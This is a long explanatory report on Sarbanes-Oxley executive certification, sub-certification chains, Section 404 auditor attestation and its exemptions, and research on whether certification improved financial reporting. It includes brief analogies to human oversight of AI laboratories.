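A form that seldom turns up problems is hard to interpret. The companies may have had few problems, or managers may have signed without thinking. Managers who knew they would have to sign may also have raised their problems weeks earlier, in which case the form worked even though no problems appeared on it. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations without comparing the signed forms with what later came out about the accounts. EY also sells advice on running the process, and its respondents were describing their own companies.

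Some of the other answers make careless signing seem plausible. Only 3 percent of the companies gave signers mandatory recurring training. About a third had no formal process for looking into concerns. And 79 percent sent the forms after the reporting period had ended, usually with no more than two weeks to reply.

The late timing lets managers consider the whole period and report things that happened just after it. But the later a problem appears, the less the company can do about it before the filing deadline. A Deloitte article in the finance executives' magazine FEI Daily warns that inconsistent sub-certifications and disconnected sign-offs concentrate the pressure late in the cycle.

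It is even less clear whether sub-certification spreads blame, because EY's survey did not cover the question and the other evidence is mostly legal opinion. FindLaw sees a risk that responsibility ends up with someone other than the chief executive, or that "no one knows where it stops." Officers' legal duties don't shrink when their managers sign, because the Section 302 certificate doesn't mention sub-certifications. But the forms could matter a great deal in a dispute over what an officer knew. Sub-certifications that reported no problems would support a claim like Richard Scrushy's that subordinates had hidden the fraud, whether or not the claim was true. A form on which a manager had written down the problem would undermine such a claim, since the officer could hardly say that nobody had told him.

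Compliance Week reported on a review of public filings that found a few companies also provide a third certificate, beyond the two that the Act requires. The extra signer might know more about the accounts than the chief executive does, or might just be another person to share the blame.

### The disclosure committee and the officers' questions

Somebody has to decide what to do with the exceptions. In 2002 the SEC recommended that each company create a committee to judge whether information is material and whether the company must disclose it. It suggested members such as the controller, the general counsel, the chief risk officer, the head of investor relations and people from the business units. At the pump maker, this committee would hear that the largest customer is leaving and decide whether the annual report must mention it.

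Large companies adopted disclosure committees first. *Disclosure committees becoming widespread* describes an early survey of some 300 public companies by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which 74 percent of large companies had a committee, against 33 percent of small ones. By 2025, at most about a tenth of the companies in EY's survey lacked one. But the committee often has little connection to the sub-certifications. The two were separate processes at 44 percent of the companies EY surveyed, while 38 percent gave the committee a summary or a fuller compilation of the answers. If the committee never receives the forms, it can't notice when several division heads mention the same supplier.

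The officers come last, and no rule obliges them to interview anyone. But an officer needs a sufficient basis for signing, at least under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Jensen case, and asking questions is the obvious way to get one. FindLaw suggests asking what supports each statement in the report, who verified it, how it could be wrong and what is missing. It also tells officers to make sure they have "read and understood" the whole filing, which goes further than the wording of the certificate.

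### An invented example with four levels

The following numbers are invented and come from no study. A warehouse clerk at the pump maker knows that $3 million of pumps recorded as sold in December are still on the shelves. She tells her supervisor. To reach the chief executive, the news has to get past the supervisor, the plant controller, the division head and the disclosure committee. Suppose each of the four would pass on nine problems in ten, independently of the others. The chance that the news arrives is then

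0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

About a third of such problems never reach the signer, even though everyone in the chain is fairly reliable. For 95 percent to get through, each level would have to pass on almost 99 percent of those it receives.

A direct reporting line helps because it skips the chain. Section 301 of the Act requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Suppose the clerk would use this line half the time, whatever her managers do, and the audit committee always tells the officers. The officers then miss the problem only if the news fails to get through the chain (34 percent) and the clerk doesn't use the line (50 percent). Both happen about 17 percent of the time, so the officers have about an 83 percent chance of hearing of the problem. Removing two of the four levels instead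 would give them an 81 percent chance.

Both calculations assume that the levels fail independently and that all problems are alike. Suppose instead that 90 percent of problems are routine, and each level passes on 95 percent of those. The other 10 percent would embarrass someone senior, and each level passes on only 45 percent of them. Averaged over all problems, each level still passes on 90 percent. The chief executive now hears of about 74 percent of all problems, more than in the first calculation, but only 4 percent of the embarrassing ones.

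This second version seems closer to how the frauds of 2002 stayed hidden. It also suggests how a signer can misjudge the chain, since a steady flow of small reports makes it look healthy. The direct line has the same weakness, because a clerk who fears the division head may also fear the hotline, although anonymity should help. The arithmetic also leaves out distortion, which may have turned "the pumps are still here" into "a timing question on one December order" by the fourth level.

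### Evidence in place of understanding

Nobody in this process has to understand all of the pump maker's accounts. The clerk understands shipping records, the controller understands when a sale counts as revenue, and the chief executive receives evidence that other people have checked their parts. The 2007 guidance allows for this. In a small, simple company, managers may learn enough from their daily involvement to identify the risks themselves. A larger company may need several people, including specialists, who "collectively" have a sufficient understanding of the accounting rules, the transactions and the role of the computer systems.

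The system still depends on understanding, but that understanding can be spread over many people several levels below the signer, who mostly receives records and other people's signatures. This is reasonable in accounting because most of the parts can be checked against something outside the accounts. If the clerk is wrong about the December sale, the pumps are still in the warehouse, and anyone can count them. Written assurances can mislead when there is nothing comparable to count, as the British bank TSB found when it relied on them before its failed computer migration in 2018.

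This is an inference, but the same process could supply the head of an AI laboratory with test results, review records and signed statements from engineers. These could all be accurate even if the engineers didn't understand parts of the system. An engineer who has never tried to explain a piece of AI-written code may not know that he can't, and could honestly sign a form saying that he is aware of no gaps in his understanding.

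The SEC requires managers to state in the Section 404 report whether the controls are effective, and to support the answer with evidence from tests. They may not write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the controls are ineffective. An equivalent rule for a laboratory would require the engineer to show that he can explain the code, which takes far longer than signing a form.

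## What the outside auditor adds, and at what cost

Section 404(a) requires managers of every public company to assess their own controls each year in the Section 404 report. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the same controls and publish a separate opinion, called the auditor attestation. Many smaller companies are exempt from 404(b).

### The Act forces disclosure and leaves the controls to the company

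Federal law has required public companies since 1977 to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that their accounts are reliable, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2013), which represents audit firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act added the yearly assessment of those controls and, for most large companies, the audit.

Sarbanes-Oxley did not prescribe any particular control. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that a company may keep a system its auditors consider weak, as long as it believes the system meets the 1977 standard and it discloses the weaknesses. The pump maker could decide that the clerk who checks shipping records isn't worth her salary, do without her, and report a material weakness.

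The pressure to fix a weakness comes from the people who read the disclosure. In one study the review covers, share prices fell by about 0.95 percent when companies disclosed material weaknesses. In another, the return that investors demanded for holding the shares rose by 0.93 percentage points around a company's first disclosure. This pressure led most companies, but not all, to fix their weaknesses. Of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006, 59 percent had fixed it by the end of the first year, and 30 percent still reported the same weakness after three years.

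A similar rule for AI laboratories would let a laboratory leave a gap in its understanding of a system if it disclosed the gap. This is an inference from the financial rule, and such a rule would work only if customers, investors or regulators reacted to the disclosure.

### What the auditor tests

In an ordinary audit, the auditor checks whether the numbers are right. At the pump maker, she could count the pumps in the warehouse and write to the customers without relying on the clerk's comparison. She would consider the controls only to judge where errors are likely, and would give investors no assurance about the controls themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reports in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that she must still tell management and the audit committee in writing about any serious control problems she identifies. An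 exempt company's board therefore still learns some of what its auditor knows about the controls.

Under Section 404(b) the auditor also has to test whether the controls are well designed and whether they work, including controls she could otherwise have ignored. She does this alongside the audit of the accounts and gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective at the end of the year. A weakness found in June and fixed by November wouldn't count against the company. The opinion doesn't cover the wider disclosure controls, so the auditor doesn't have to test whether news of a departing customer reaches the officers.

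The company pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen had assured Enron's audit committee that the company's controls had no material weaknesses. The Act moved the hiring and paying of auditors from management to the audit committee. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Congress also created a supervisor for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, auditors answered to state licensing authorities and a part-time board that audit firms dominated. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. It is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Fees on companies and audit firms fund it, which protects it somewhat from Congress. In 2014, according to Coates and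 Srinivasan, it had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million.

Supervision has not made auditors fully independent of their clients. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) responded to significant problems the board had observed in audits of internal control. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Joseph V. Carcello* (2012), an accounting professor questioned whether auditors were skeptical enough. He cited a proposal in which one of the largest firms told a prospective client that its auditor should be "a partner in supporting and helping" the company achieve its goals. He also objected that the board's disciplinary cases stayed secret until they were over, and that the accused auditor could keep signing reports in the meantime.

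### The 2007 standard

The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, adopted in 2004, provoked so many complaints about cost that the board replaced it three years later. The 2007 standard let auditors concentrate on the controls where a serious error was most likely, do less at smaller companies, and rely more on others' work. In a later SEC survey, most respondents said the changes had cut their costs by a quarter or more each year.

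Coates and Srinivasan also list a change that let auditors replace elaborate walkthroughs with other tests. A walkthrough can reveal whether employees understand their part of the process, but it is slow, so it was a natural target for savings. Examiners who had to question an AI laboratory's engineers about AI-written code would probably face the same pressure to cut costs, though this too is an inference.

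### Which companies are exempt

The exemptions depend mainly on *public float*, the market value of the shares that public investors hold. GAO gives these thresholds as of June 2025:

| Company | Auditor attestation required? |
|---|---|
| Float under $75 million | No |
| Float from $75 million to under $700 million, revenue under $100 million | No |
| Float from $75 million to under $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes, unless it is an emerging growth company |
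| Float of $700 million or more | Yes |
| Emerging growth company: revenue under $1.235 billion, for up to five years after going public | No |

The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies under $75 million. Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010 and exempted emerging growth companies in 2012. The SEC added the revenue test in 2020, partly for biotechnology firms that investors value highly years before they have anything to sell.

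Congress asked the SEC to study the burden of auditor attestation on companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million. One of the study's two main goals was to keep the existing investor protections, according to FindKnowDo's *Study and Recommendations on Section 404(b) of SOX for Small Public Issuers* (2011). But on 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies whose float has reached $2 billion for two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026).

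The SEC estimates that its proposal would exempt 80.8 percent of the roughly 6,000 companies filing on domestic forms from the auditor's attestation, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. But the other 19.2 percent account for 93.5 percent of the total public float, so nearly all the money in the market would still be in companies with audited controls. FilePoint (2026) puts the share of companies in the top category today at 35.4 percent. Some companies below that category also need the attestation now, so more would lose it than the drop from 35.4 to 19.2 percent suggests. FilePoint gives 20 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on the proposal.

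The proposal's second condition, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), is that a company would need at least 60 consecutive months of reporting to the SEC before the requirement applied. An AI laboratory that went public, however large, could therefore go about five years without an outside opinion on its financial controls.

### What auditors find that managers miss

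For about two years after the Act, officers signed Section 302 certificates without a full yearly assessment of internal controls or an auditor's opinion on them. Larger companies began to have both in 2004. In 2005 auditors judged the controls ineffective at 16.9 percent of the companies they examined, and that share later fell. Many officers had probably been signing certificates at companies with material weaknesses, although some of them had already disclosed the problem. It's hard to say how much credit the auditors deserve, because managers were doing their own first full assessments at the same time.

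A 2011 study by Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham examined whether managers or auditors had found each control deficiency at companies with revenue of $1 billion or less, using samples from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005. Auditors had found 72 percent of them, according to *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*, an account from the researchers' own university, Bentley. Carcello puts the figure at about 75 percent for deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed. Managers missed these problems even though they knew auditors would soon run their own tests.

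When managers did find a problem, they tended to rate it as less severe than the auditors did, and the auditors frequently overruled them. This may be the more important result for anyone who has to rely on a company's self-assessment. Suppose the pump maker's managers discover that nobody checked the December sales for three weeks. If they call it a minor lapse, investors never hear of it unless the auditor overrules them and calls it a material weakness, which goes into the annual report.

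The headline figure may make managers look worse than they are. It counts only unfixed deficiencies, which leaves out whatever managers found and repaired earlier in the year. The study also covers the first two years, when managers had little practice. Some may have skimped on their own tests because they were paying an auditor to test the controls anyway. Even so, managers will probably keep playing down problems as they gain experience, because they still have a reason to prefer a good verdict. The leaders of an AI laboratory would have a similar reason to call a comprehension gap minor.

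Restatement rates give less support for auditing controls. According to SEC figures in GAO's report, an average of 2.5 percent of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies with audited controls. If the audits prevented many errors, the mid-sized companies should have had a lower rate. But a company restates only when somebody finds an error, and auditors who test controls may find more. Emerging growth companies, which are also exempt, had a rate of 4 percent, but they are younger too.

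Audited reports seem more informative. A 2019 study by Binod Guragi and Paul Hutchinson, which GAO cites, found that reported weaknesses were more closely associated with restatements at companies whose auditors had tested the controls.

The reports also contain some indirect evidence about understanding. In Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, which covers reports for 2021, the most common problem at companies with ineffective controls was a shortage of qualified accounting staff. Auditors cited this in 48.7 percent of their unfavorable opinions, and managers in 71.5 percent of theirs. A company can therefore fail its control assessment because too few of its staff understand the accounts, even though nobody signs a statement that they do.

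### What happened at the $75 million line

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) provides the strongest evidence on cause and effect. In 2004, US companies with a public float of $75 million or more had to comply with Section 404, while those with less could wait. A company at $74 million and one at $76 million were otherwise much alike, and both were exposed to the Enron scandal, the same economy and the same new stock exchange rules. If their audit fees or accounts then diverged, Section 404 is the likely cause.

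Filing a control report raised audit fees by 86 percent, according to Coates and Srinivasan's summary of the results. For the average company in the comparison, the increase was roughly $528,000 in one year, or about 0.4 percent of its market value of about $135 million. The companies above the line also reported lower accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash. Iliev interpreted this as more cautious accounting, and found that on balance compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

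The method can't support the same conclusion about large companies. Every US company with a float of $5 billion had to comply, so there was no exempt group to compare them with. A large company spreads the fixed costs over far more revenue, and the benefits could also differ because more investors depend on its accounts.

Even for small companies, the domestic comparison measures the combined effect of Section 404's requirements, because companies above the line became subject to management's assessment and the auditor's opinion at the same time. The study also used foreign companies, because those under $700 million could delay the auditor's opinion but not management's assessment. The cost figures come from the first year under the 2004 standard, before companies had learned how to do the work and before the PCAOB loosened the rules.

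Some companies may also have kept themselves below $75 million to avoid the rule. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman that found evidence of this. If many of the companies just under the threshold did so, the two groups were less alike than the method assumes.

Albuquerque and Zhu used the same cutoff to test the complaint that the Act made companies afraid to invest. Investment fell at the small companies that had to comply, but it fell similarly at the exempt ones, so Section 404 was probably not the reason.

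### What compliance costs now

Nobody knows exactly what the auditor attestation costs, because auditors charge a single fee for the accounts and the controls. GAO estimated the cost from changes in total audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median increase was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the requirement began to apply. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies paid for a rehearsal, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

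Companies also grow as they cross the thresholds, and bigger companies pay more for audits anyway. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that audit fees were 19 percent higher when companies were subject to the requirement than when they were exempt. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

Older studies found larger increases in audit fees. William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson's 2011 study of small companies, according to GAO, found that fees rose by more than 50 percent in the year a company lost its exemption between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent at companies that had been covered all along. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) examined the fees of 238 companies that crossed the exemption threshold between 2007 and 2014 and also estimated an increase. They noted that exempt companies also save the time managers and employees would otherwise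 spend with auditors. The attestation may have become cheaper to start, since the recent figure is lower, but the samples differ too much to be sure.

Exempt companies still have to pay for management's own assessment. In a 2023 Protiviti survey, which GAO cites, companies with one location spent an average of about $700,000 on internal compliance, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue averaged about $1.8 million, which is less than 0.02 percent of their revenue.

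An audit committee member at one company told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing its controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007.

New software can raise costs before it lowers them. According to financial executives GAO interviewed, auditors must test a new system in its first year of use. A laboratory that keeps replacing its AI-built systems might keep paying for first-year testing and never reach the savings.

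### Whether it is worth the money

Critics say the cost keeps companies off the stock market. Reason's *Sarbanes-Oxley Promised To Protect Investors. It Ended Up Freezing Them Out* (2025) argues that many large companies now owned by private equity funds would have gone public without the Act, and that ordinary investors missed the gains. Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, calls the attestation a "duplicative audit" in PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. One biotechnology company with no revenue told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, money it could otherwise spend on research.

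The evidence that compliance is expensive for small companies is much better than the evidence that the Act kept them from going public. The evidence on cost includes Iliev's finding that small companies' market value fell. On listings, Coates and Srinivasan report that small companies stopped going public in large numbers in 2001, before the Act existed, and that the number going public did not recover after Congress exempted them.

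Defenders reply that the audit is most useful at small companies. The Center for Audit Quality and Council of Institutional Investors (2011), which represent auditors and large investors, urged Congress not to exempt any more companies. Auditors earn the fees, so their support is unsurprising, but investors, who pay those fees indirectly, took the same side. Carcello told Congress that the most serious control problems tend to occur at smaller and younger companies, and that companies the SEC charges with accounting fraud are also relatively small.

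They can also point to a study of 14,000 auditor opinions on large and mid-sized companies, described in Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with fraud*. In almost 30 percent of the frauds that came to light, an auditor had already reported a material weakness. Such reports are a useful warning, although most of the frauds came without one and most reported weaknesses did not lead to fraud.

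Some of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays. In a 2013 GAO survey that Coates and Srinivasan describe, 52 percent of companies said the attestation gave them more confidence in other companies' reports, but only 30 percent thought it had raised investors' confidence in their own. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits may therefore buy less auditing than is good for the market, which is an argument for making the attestation compulsory.

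This argument doesn't settle where the size cutoff for exemption should be. The average company in Iliev's comparison was worth about $135 million, while the 2026 proposal would exempt companies with floats of up to $2 billion. The best evidence that compliance costs more than it is worth therefore comes from companies far smaller than many of those the proposal would exempt.

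## Whether certification improved financial reporting

The SEC's order of June 2002 let researchers test certification almost at once, because hundreds of sworn statements arrived within a few weeks. If a sworn statement made investors trust a company's accounts more, the company's share price should have risen when the statement arrived. Several teams looked for that rise, largely in the same companies, and disagree about whether it happened.

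### How an event study works

The teams used versions of one method, the event study. The researcher estimates how a share usually moves with the market. Suppose the pump maker's shares normally rise by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. On the day its officers certify, the market rises by 1 percent and the pump maker's shares rise by 1.5 percent. The extra 0.3 percentage points are the *abnormal return*. Researchers often give this as 30 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

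A single abnormal return proves little, since a share can rise because of a new order or a rumor. Researchers therefore average the returns of many companies and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical share moves about 2 percent a day for reasons specific to its company. The average across 40 companies would still vary by about 0.3 percent by chance (2 ÷ √40). Across 688 companies it would vary by only about 0.08 percent, so a large sample can detect effects that a small one would miss.

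This calculation assumes that the companies' share prices moved independently. That was doubtful in August 2002, because most officers certified within the same few days and one piece of news could move many share prices together.

### Four studies of one summer

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the 688 companies with a certification deadline of 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* reports no market reaction when officers certified, and none on 15 August for the companies whose officers failed to certify. Haslem's explanation, quoted in *FSU researcher* (Yeager 2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad." This is plausible for the companies that failed to certify, since most were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble.

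Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied companies under the same order and found positive abnormal returns on average for those that certified by 14 August. The returns were higher for companies that were under investigation, had Arthur Andersen as their auditor, or recorded revenue aggressively. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell the certifying companies' shares also narrowed. Dealers widen that gap when they fear trading with better-informed traders, so the narrowing suggests that outsiders felt less at a disadvantage.

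That pattern makes sense, because a signature can raise a share price only to the extent that investors doubted the officers would sign. Suppose a company's shares would fall by 10 percent if its officers refused, and investors put the chance of a refusal at 2 percent. The price already includes a discount of about 0.2 percent for that risk, so it can rise by only that much when the officers sign. If the company were suspect and the chance were 20 percent, the rise would be about 2 percent. Nearly all the companies did certify, so for most of them even a signature that investors fully believed would have produced a tiny return.

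Certification might have a larger effect at banks, because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 42 companies that own banks. Their shares had an average abnormal return of 30 to 60 basis points on the day of certification, mostly because of the companies that certified before the deadline.

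The result changed when Hirtle revised the paper in 2005. With 40 banks, the average return on the day was 20 to 30 basis points, which could have been chance. The ten early certifiers in the calculation still gained an average of 80 to 100 basis points. Roughly half of that average came from the first two, North Fork and Hibernia, which gained 220 to 245 basis points on 31 July.

Shares in the other banks also rose on 31 July. Hirtle attributes this to investors concluding, after the first two banks certified, that the rest would too. Each bank's return on that day plus the return on its own certification day comes to 85 to 100 basis points. The other banks' rise on 31 July was not statistically significant in the 2003 version but generally was in the revision, so the conclusion depends a good deal on details of the method.

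The revision does include a comparison with the 25 next-largest banks, which were too small for the SEC's order. Their shares showed no abnormal return on the same days. If general news about banking had caused the rise, it should have lifted these shares too, so the comparison makes the result harder to dismiss.

In the fourth study, which Griffin (2003) sent to the SEC, Griffin and David Lont measured the size of price movements and ignored their direction. Suppose half the certifying companies' shares rise by 2 percent and the other half fall by 2 percent. The average return is zero, so an ordinary event study would detect no reaction. But if these shares usually move by only 1.5 percent, investors have reacted to something.

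Griffin and Lont studied 645 companies, using the same companies' filings from 1995 to 2001 as a comparison. Price movements were unusually large around the SEC's order in June, the passage of the Act on 25 July, and the SEC's proposal on 2 August to extend certification to every company. After they adjusted for earnings announcements and company size, price movements around the certifications themselves were unusually large only for certifications filed on 14 August.

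They also criticized the method behind the finding of no reaction. Bhattacharya's team had compared companies that had certified with companies that had not yet certified, although most of the second group soon would. The team's measure of normal price movement included the days on which a reaction might have occurred. The team also did not account for earnings announcements, some of which fell on days it tested.

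Griffin and Lont's three-day window around the passage of the Act is also a problem, because it includes 24 July 2002, when the Dow Jones index rose by more than 6 percent. Subtracting the market's rise removes the average effect of such a day, but the returns of individual shares also vary more widely around the average when the market is turbulent.

Even if certification caused the larger movements, they are not a sign of trust. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. This result is compatible with Bhattacharya's, since investors could be unsettled without agreeing on whether the news was good. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the two papers could not be reconciled because their methods differed. The disagreement with Chang and colleagues is harder to explain, because both teams measured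 average returns in overlapping samples. It probably comes from differences in which companies and event days they chose and how they defined normal returns.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification*, found that returns varied with the chief executive's shareholdings and seats on other boards, so who signed may have mattered. Bai and colleagues reported positive returns for companies whose officers signed the exact form, but their figures are hard to believe. They measure each return as a multiple of its normal variation and report an average of about 125, when even 3 would be unusual.

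### Why a flat share price leaves the main question open

Haslem told Yeager that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit." His study can't support so broad a conclusion. The order mostly concerned reports that companies had already filed, so share prices could only show whether investors learned something new about old accounts from a signature, not whether officers ask more questions about upcoming accounts when they expect to sign them.

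A change in conduct might even lower the share price. Suppose the pump maker's finance chief, nervous about signing, reviews last year's sales and finds the $3 million that should have been recorded in January. The company corrects its accounts and the shares fall. An event study would show a negative return, even though certification had done what Congress wanted.

Investors might also have priced in better conduct weeks earlier, when they realized that certification was coming. Some researchers therefore measured share prices while Congress was debating the Act. Coates and Srinivasan describe one such study in which prices fell and three in which they rose. The economist Christian Leuz pointed out that other bad news, some of it about Iraq, came out on the dates used in the study that found a fall. Investors in July 2002 also could not have known how regulators would later apply the Act.

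### How accounts changed after 2002

The accounts themselves offer more direct evidence of whether conduct improved. Researchers can't observe honesty in them, so they look for signs of *earnings management*, the practice of adjusting profits to reach a target.

Suppose the pump maker is $1 million short of the profit that analysts expect. Its finance chief could manage profit through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills, which raises this year's profit without bringing in any cash. Or the company could manage profit through real business decisions, such as postponing $1 million of factory maintenance. The accounts would be accurate, because the maintenance really didn't happen, but the machines might break down next year.

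The best-known study of both methods is Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. It uses the accounts of 8,157 companies outside the financial sector from 1987 to 2005. To find suspicious estimates, the researchers started with accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash from its operations. Some accruals are normal, especially at a growing company whose customers haven't paid yet. For each industry and year, the researchers estimated the normal level with this equation:

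accruals ÷ A = k₁ × (1 ÷ A) + k₂ × (change in revenue ÷ A) + k₃ × (plant and equipment ÷ A) + remainder

A is the company's total assets in the previous year, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the values that fit the industry best. The remainder is the part of accruals that growth and equipment don't explain. If the pump maker has $3 million of accruals and the equation predicts $2 million, the other $1 million may reflect a manager's choices or, as the researchers acknowledge, may have an innocent cause that the equation omits.

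Cohen and colleagues found that earnings management through accounting estimates rose steadily from 1987, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Earnings management through real business decisions declined before the Act and increased after it. Companies that had barely reached a target, such as last year's profit or the analysts' forecast, made the same shift from estimates to real decisions.

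The shift makes sense because an auditor or regulator can challenge an estimate about unpaid bills but has little reason to question a decision to postpone maintenance. In a survey that the paper cites, 80 percent of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. An officer who does this can still sign the Section 302 certificate truthfully. If the study is right, shareholders got more reliable accounts, but companies sometimes made worse decisions.

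However, the study doesn't show how much of this came from certification. Cohen and colleagues also found that earnings management through accounting estimates had risen alongside pay in shares and options, which rewards executives for a high share price. It was also at a peak before the Act, so it was likely to fall anyway.

The shift from accrual to real earnings management is now in doubt. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis "with mixed success." Their results supported many of its conclusions, but the two trends depended partly on how they set up the tests, and companies seemed less inclined to substitute one method for the other after the Act.

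*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* covers a longer period, 1996 to 2018. It reports that earnings management through estimates fell soon after the reforms but, with other influences controlled for, later returned to its old level. Earnings management through real business decisions fell and stayed lower, which contradicts Cohen and colleagues.

The return to the old level makes it less clear that the certificate caused the first improvement, since officers kept signing every quarter. Either the signature lost its effect as it became familiar, or something else had caused the improvement, such as the publicity around the scandals. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

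### Studies aimed at the certificates

A few researchers tried to separate the effect of the certificates from that of the rest of the Act. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou studied whether accounts became more cautious once executives had to certify them, and found that companies began to recognize losses sooner. At the pump maker, this would mean writing off a doubtful $2 million debt this year instead of waiting another year in the hope that the customer pays.

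This is what one would expect from officers who fear punishment for overstating profits, but it isn't the same as greater accuracy. An officer who is too quick to write off debts makes the company look worse than it is, and investors who sell as a result lose money too.

Officers certify quarterly reports, but management fully assesses internal controls only once a year, so quarterly reports can help separate the effect of certification from that of the assessment. In *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, Mastrolia (2010) counted companies whose profits only just reached the analysts' forecast. Some companies will do so by chance, but an unusually large number suggests that managers have been adjusting earnings to reach the forecast. After Sections 302 and 906 took effect, fewer companies just reached the forecast in the second, third and fourth quarters.

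Managers may also have had less reason to look for an extra cent of earnings after 2002, whether or not they had to sign a certification. According to research that Coates and Srinivasan review, investors paid a premium for companies that met forecasts before 2002 and stopped paying it afterwards.

Another study of the same two sections, which used accruals, found that quarterly reporting improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the Act and got worse at those that had done little of it. Certification may have restrained the most aggressive companies, but both changes could also have happened without the Act, because companies with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

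Evidence from voluntary certificates has a similar weakness. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate profits. Officers with clean accounts have the least to fear from signing, so honest reporting may have led to certification rather than resulted from it. When the law requires all companies' officers to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes honest companies from the others.

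### The missing control group

The ideal test would compare companies whose officers had to certify with similar companies whose officers did not. In the United States, almost no companies could serve as the second group. The June 2002 order applied only to companies with more than $1.2 billion of revenue, but the SEC extended certification to all companies about two months later, which was too soon for any difference between the two groups' accounts to appear.

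Reporting quality seems to have improved after 2002, but the Act covered every large company at once, so researchers can't tell what would have happened without it. This is Coates and Srinivasan's main objection to the whole literature on the Act. Investors who had just lost money at Enron and WorldCom might have demanded better accounts anyway, and the stock exchanges changed their rules in the same period.

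The Act also made many changes at once, so it is hard to credit any single provision. One study in the review found that auditors were the first to detect 6 percent of corporate frauds before the Act and 24 percent afterwards, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. Inspections of auditors and the SEC's larger budget may have contributed more to these increases than executives' signatures did. Coates and Srinivasan write that certification seems to have helped, but they don't estimate by how much.

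The evidence on Section 404 is better than the evidence on Section 302 because some companies had to comply with Section 404 before others, which allowed Iliev to compare companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. A rule for AI laboratories could also be phased in, covering some systems first and the rest later. This is an inference, and a comparison involving only a few laboratories would be much weaker than one between thousands of companies.

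### India's annual and quarterly accounts

A recent study from India comes closer to having a control group. *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?* (Shette and Kuntluru, 2025) examined 4,128 listed companies in the two years before and the two years after the Companies Act 2013. According to the study, the law made executive certification mandatory for annual accounts but not for quarterly ones, so each company produced both kinds of accounts, usually under the same officers.

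The researchers looked for signs that managers had rounded up profits. A manager with a profit of 19.8 million rupees may be tempted to report 20.1 million instead, because it looks much better. If many managers do this, too many profits will have 0 as their second digit and too few will have 9. Under Benford's law, a mathematical rule about how often each digit occurs in many kinds of data, about 12 percent of second digits should be 0 and about 8.5 percent should be 9.

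Before the law, annual profits departed from these shares by more than chance would explain, but afterwards they didn't. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. If a general change in Indian business had caused the better annual figures, one might expect the quarterly figures to improve too.

This is probably the most suggestive evidence that certification itself can change accounts, but it has several limits:

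- The same law changed other things, including rules on auditors and internal controls, and these may have affected annual accounts more. Auditors also check annual accounts much more thoroughly than quarterly ones.
- Certification wasn't entirely new. India's stock exchange rules had required executives to certify annual accounts to their boards since 2006, so the 2013 law may only have strengthened the duty.
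- A significant departure before the law and an insignificant one after it don't establish that the difference between the two periods is itself significant.
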